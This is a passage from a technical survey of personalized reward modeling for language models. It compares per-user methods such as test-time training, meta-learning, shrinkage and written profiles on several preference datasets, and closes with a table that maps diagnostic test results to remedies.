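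Their alternative, P-TTT, changes some of the network's parameters for each user. Let $k_i^+$ and $k_i^-$ be the network's internal representations of the chosen and rejected responses in the user's comparison $i$. In a simplified one-layer version, a new response with representation $k$ gets a bonus proportional to

$$\sum_i (k_i^+ - k_i^-)\cdot k$$

Responses score higher the more they resemble what the user chose and lower the more they resemble what the user rejected. Swapping all the labels reverses the bonus exactly, and in the full network it changed 78% of predictions. The sum over $i$ is a vector with as many dimensions as the network's internal layer, so P-TTT doesn't restrict the user to $K$ dimensions. This vector is also the direction of the first step of a logistic regression that starts from zero, which may limit overfitting.

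The table shows accuracy with the 0.5-billion-parameter model.

| Method | UF-P-2 | UF-P-4 | PersonalLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared model | 49.9% | 58.4% | 48.8% |
| Past choices in the prompt | 53.3% | 60.5% | 51.1% |
| Meta Reward Modeling | 69.6% | 59.4% | 58.2% |
| P-TTT | 75.4% | 64.0% | 61.3% |

All the users are simulated, and on two of the datasets the shared model does no better than guessing, so the test pairs reflect almost no shared preferences. Real datasets reflect far more, and even PersonalLLM can. When Lee and colleagues drew its simulated users' weights in other ways, a shared model scored more than 90%. P-TTT seems good at inferring strong individual preferences, but these results don't show that real users have preferences that strong.

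Learning from past choices in the input has another problem. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) prove in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* that a simple one-layer transformer can remain biased for a new kind of user even with unlimited examples. For example, if there is a single component and the two responses always differ by one point on it, a user with weight $\theta$ has an average choice of $\tanh(\theta/2)$, coded from −1 to 1. The transformer can only multiply this average by a constant. If the constant is right for a user with a weight of 1, the transformer estimates a weight of 2.1 for a user whose true weight is 4. It then predicts that this user will choose the preferred response 89% of the time, when the true rate is 98%.

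The failure comes from how this transformer uses binary choices, although Sun and colleagues conclude that the choices don't contain enough information. A logistic regression on the same choices would recover the correct weight, because how often a user picks a response reveals the strength of the preference. Adding response times, as they propose, may still help when there are few choices to learn from, since people decide faster when one option is clearly better. They tested this on 42 people choosing between foods, treating a small group of participants as a new kind of user. With 16 examples, accuracy for this group rose from 63% to 71%. Each food was described by the participant's own ratings, which makes the task much easier than judging text. With long text, differences in reading time would also obscure any signal from response times.

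### Written profiles

A written profile can mention a taste that no component measures. For example, Farah can write "I like jokes", and a language model will interpret this correctly without any training data about humour.

In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers with a description of the user's tastes in the prompt beat its ordinary answers 68% of the time. Choosing the best of ten models' ordinary answers for each user and prompt won 65% of the time on the same prompts, and combining the two approaches won 77%. But all these win rates come from a preference model fitted to Chatbot Arena votes, which also supplied the tastes in the descriptions. Its estimate of how much users value links accounts for 42% of the gain over a fresh answer without the description. The fit also treats each vote separately, so its estimate of how much tastes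 vary depends heavily on the assumed shape of the distribution.

*Rethinking Personalized Generation* combines profiles with selection. A language model reads the user's profile and writes 64 candidate texts. A small network with 2.8 million parameters then uses the language model's representations of the task, the profile and each candidate to predict how closely the candidate will match what the user actually wrote. The method needs no preference comparisons. Good selection could improve the result a lot. Picking the candidate with the greatest word overlap with the user's own text kept improving the result up to 64 candidates, but general-purpose reward models captured at most 23% of that improvement.

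On explanations of Amazon recommendations, the small network reached an overlap score of 0.264. VPL scored 0.263 and LoRe 0.250, although both had the user's labeled comparisons, and GPO scored highest, at 0.269. The earlier swap test showed that the network's choices barely depended on whose profile it received, so its score mostly reflects its ability to pick candidates that suit users in general. To measure what the profile contributes, a developer should also swap profiles before the language model writes the candidates.

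### Too many dimensions for the data

If users have given too few answers for the number of dimensions, their individual weights predict training choices well but predict held-out choices worse than the population direction does. This gap closes as answers accumulate. LoRe's fit to Community Alignment, described earlier, is an extreme case. As shown earlier, a user's own estimated weight beats the population average only if its error variance $s^2$ is smaller than $\tau^2$, the variance of users' true weights.

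Shrinkage toward the population direction changes this trade-off. The best compromise between the user's own estimate and the population average has an error variance of

$$\frac{\tau^2 s^2}{\tau^2+s^2}$$

This is always smaller than both $\tau^2$ and $s^2$. For users' taste for lists in Community Alignment, the compromise has an error variance of 0.12 after ten answers, compared with 0.18 for the population average and 0.40 for the user's own estimate. With the right amount of shrinkage, individual weights therefore do no harm on average. But shrinkage can't create a benefit, and when Eldagla and colleagues used it on new users, the individual terms still added nothing.

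Meta Reward Modeling produces shrinkage in another way. For each training user, Cai and colleagues start from common weights, take one step toward fitting a tenth of the user's comparisons, and measure the error on the rest. They then adjust the common weights and the components to reduce that error. They also give more influence to users who remain hard to predict after the step. A user with error $L_u$ counts in proportion to

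$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{L_u-\tau}{\gamma}\right)$$

where $\tau$ is now a threshold, set at the median error in their main experiments, and $\gamma$ controls how sharply influence rises around it.

On PRISM, removing parts of the method gave these accuracies for new users:

| Version | All users | Worst tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 64.9% | 37.9% |
| No extra emphasis on hard users | 64.5% | 37.2% |
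| Weights trained separately for each user | 63.1% | 36.1% |
| Shared model, for comparison | 64.2% | not given |

Separately trained weights did worse than the shared model, but not when they started from common weights. Emphasizing hard users added less than a point, even for the worst tenth. Concentrating on only the hardest 10% of each batch worked less well than concentrating on the hardest half, perhaps because many hard users answer inconsistently.

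The individual part of a user's reward function may also be tiny. Cai and colleagues use the Adam optimizer, whose first step moves each weight by about the learning rate (0.001 on PRISM). Unless the starting weights are similarly small, a user's reward function after one step is almost the same as everyone else's.

Lee and colleagues' method, VRF, represents each user by a distribution and reduces the influence of comparisons on which the components disagree. The table shows average accuracy over training and new users.

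| Data | Shared model | PAL | LoRe | VRF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, very diverse (simulated) | 90.4% | 89.0% | 89.0% | 95.3% |
| Reddit TLDR, 150 pairs per worker | 60.9% | 61.2% | 61.7% | 62.9% |
| PRISM | 60.1% | 60.8% | 60.0% | 61.8% |

The gains on real users are about two points, larger than in most comparisons so far. But all these models start from a language model with only 0.6 billion parameters. Cai and colleagues' shared model scored 64.4% on PRISM using embeddings from an 8-billion-parameter reward model. The splits differ, but a better shared model appears to help more than uncertainty-aware weights.

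The training loss also affects accuracy. When Lee and colleagues replaced it with the ordinary loss, accuracy on PRISM fell to 58.2%, below that of the shared model. Since the uncertainty correction can improve accuracy only through training, it may work mainly by reducing overfitting.

VRF's probabilities were better calibrated than the shared model's on PRISM, with an average gap between predicted and actual frequencies of 0.027 instead of 0.084. However, the shared model's average log loss there was 0.686, hardly better than the 0.693 from predicting 50% every time, and on TLDR its loss was worse than 0.693. The shared model was badly overconfident, and dividing all its rewards by a constant chosen on validation data might have fixed much of the problem without individual weights.

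### Weights that change with the prompt

When users' weights depend on context, a model can do well on a random split of the prompts but badly on a split by topic, as happened with Gita. A larger $K$ helps only if the new components distinguish the contexts, and more answers from the same topic don't help.

A shift that all users share is the remedy that needs the least data from each user, because everyone's data helps to estimate it. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* uses a model of this form, with a constant deviation for each user. Compared with always using the best single LLM, choosing among ten LLMs' answers by prompt alone won 54% of the time, assigning each user one LLM for all prompts won 55%, and choosing answers by both prompt and user won 65%. These win rates are again the fitted model's predictions. They also aren't evidence that individual tastes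 change with the prompt, since the model assumes that they don't. Much of the rise from 55% to 65% comes from choosing a separate answer for each prompt instead of one LLM for all prompts.

If a user's weights change with context, the mixture model of Shen and colleagues can adjust them. It starts from weights learned on the whole dataset, then raises the weights of the reward functions that best predict a small set of labeled examples for the current context. This improved on fixed weights by two to four points in an evaluation that used rating criteria in place of users.

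A user's preferences can depend on context that the prompt doesn't reveal. Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that a person's preferences vary with urgency, expertise and emotional state, so the same user may want different answers when exploring a topic and when making a critical decision. This position paper does not measure how often that happens. If preferences often depend on context missing from the prompt, no function of the prompt will recover the right weights, and the system has to ask the user what the answer is for or let the user specify it.

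### No stable signal

A user may also have no stable individual preference among the responses offered. The most direct way to detect this is to ask the same questions more than once. Without repeats, it shows up as a flat adaptation curve at every $K$, although a weak embedding can also cause that.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* searched PRISM and another dataset for cases where the same annotator gave similar prompts scores at least 15 points apart. Such inconsistencies were routine for the typical annotator, not just for a few careless ones. Some may be reasonable reactions to real differences between the items. But the repeat test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used identical pairs, and almost a third of choices still changed within three days.

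None of the methods above helps in this case, and a flexible method can do harm by fitting noise. The remedy is to use the shared model alone and spend the budget on improving it. Dong and colleagues found that fine-tuning on individual preferences can lower accuracy on safety, and using only the shared model also avoids that risk. Users can still say what they want in the prompt.

### Preferences that no reward function fits

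If someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, a reward function would need $r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A)$, which is impossible. So no reward function can represent this person's preferences, however many dimensions it has.

Cycles in a group's preferences are a different matter. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) points out that three people are enough to create one. Suppose they rank the responses ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so no shared reward can match the majority on every pair. Yet each person has an ordinary ranking. Giving each person's responses rewards of 1, 0 and −1 produces this table:

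| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Second person | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Third person | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The table's rows add up to zero, so it has rank two, and two signed dimensions predict every choice. A cycle in pooled data is therefore a reason to try individual weights.

To represent one person's cyclic preferences, the developer needs a model that scores pairs of responses directly. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes models in which the score $s(y,y')$ changes sign when the two responses swap places. For example, if A, B and C are equally spaced around a circle and the score is the sine of the angle from the first response to the second, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

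Developers should first rule out noise, which can also produce cycles. Someone who chooses at random between each pair of three responses produces a cycle 25% of the time, and someone who follows a firm ranking in 89% of choices still produces one about 10% of the time. Cycles are evidence of cyclic preferences only if they recur in the same direction when the questions are repeated. Community Alignment can't provide this evidence because picking the best of four responses never creates a cycle. PRISM's opening ratings can't provide it either, because numbers on a slider always form a ranking.

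### From test results to action

The repeat test should come first, because without a stable individual signal the other remedies have nothing to work on.

| Test result | Likely cause | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Users agree with themselves no more than with each other | No stable individual signal | Use the shared model and improve it |
| Individual weights add nothing, and the test misses a planted taste of realistic strength | The test is too weak | Collect more answers per user before deciding |
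| Individual weights add nothing, but the test finds the planted taste | Differences are small, or the embedding doesn't capture them | Try another embedding, then use the shared model |
| Individual weights do worse than the population direction after 10 answers and better after 50 | Too many dimensions for the data | Shrink toward the population direction or reduce $K$ |
| New users' accuracy levels off below training users' accuracy with equal numbers of answers | The basis lacks a dimension | Recruit similar users and add a component; offer written profiles meanwhile |
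| Accuracy is good on average but poor for users whose *training* choices are unusual | Rare tastes lie outside the span | Give their data more weight; train separate models for users with thousands of comparisons |
| Accuracy is good on a random split and poor across topics | Weights change with the prompt | Add a shared shift for each topic, then individual weights by topic if the data allow |
| Swapping a user's chosen and rejected labels hardly changes predictions | The model doesn't use the labels | Fit weights by logistic regression, or try test-time training |
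| The same person's cycles recur when questions are repeated | No reward function fits | Use a model that scores pairs directly |
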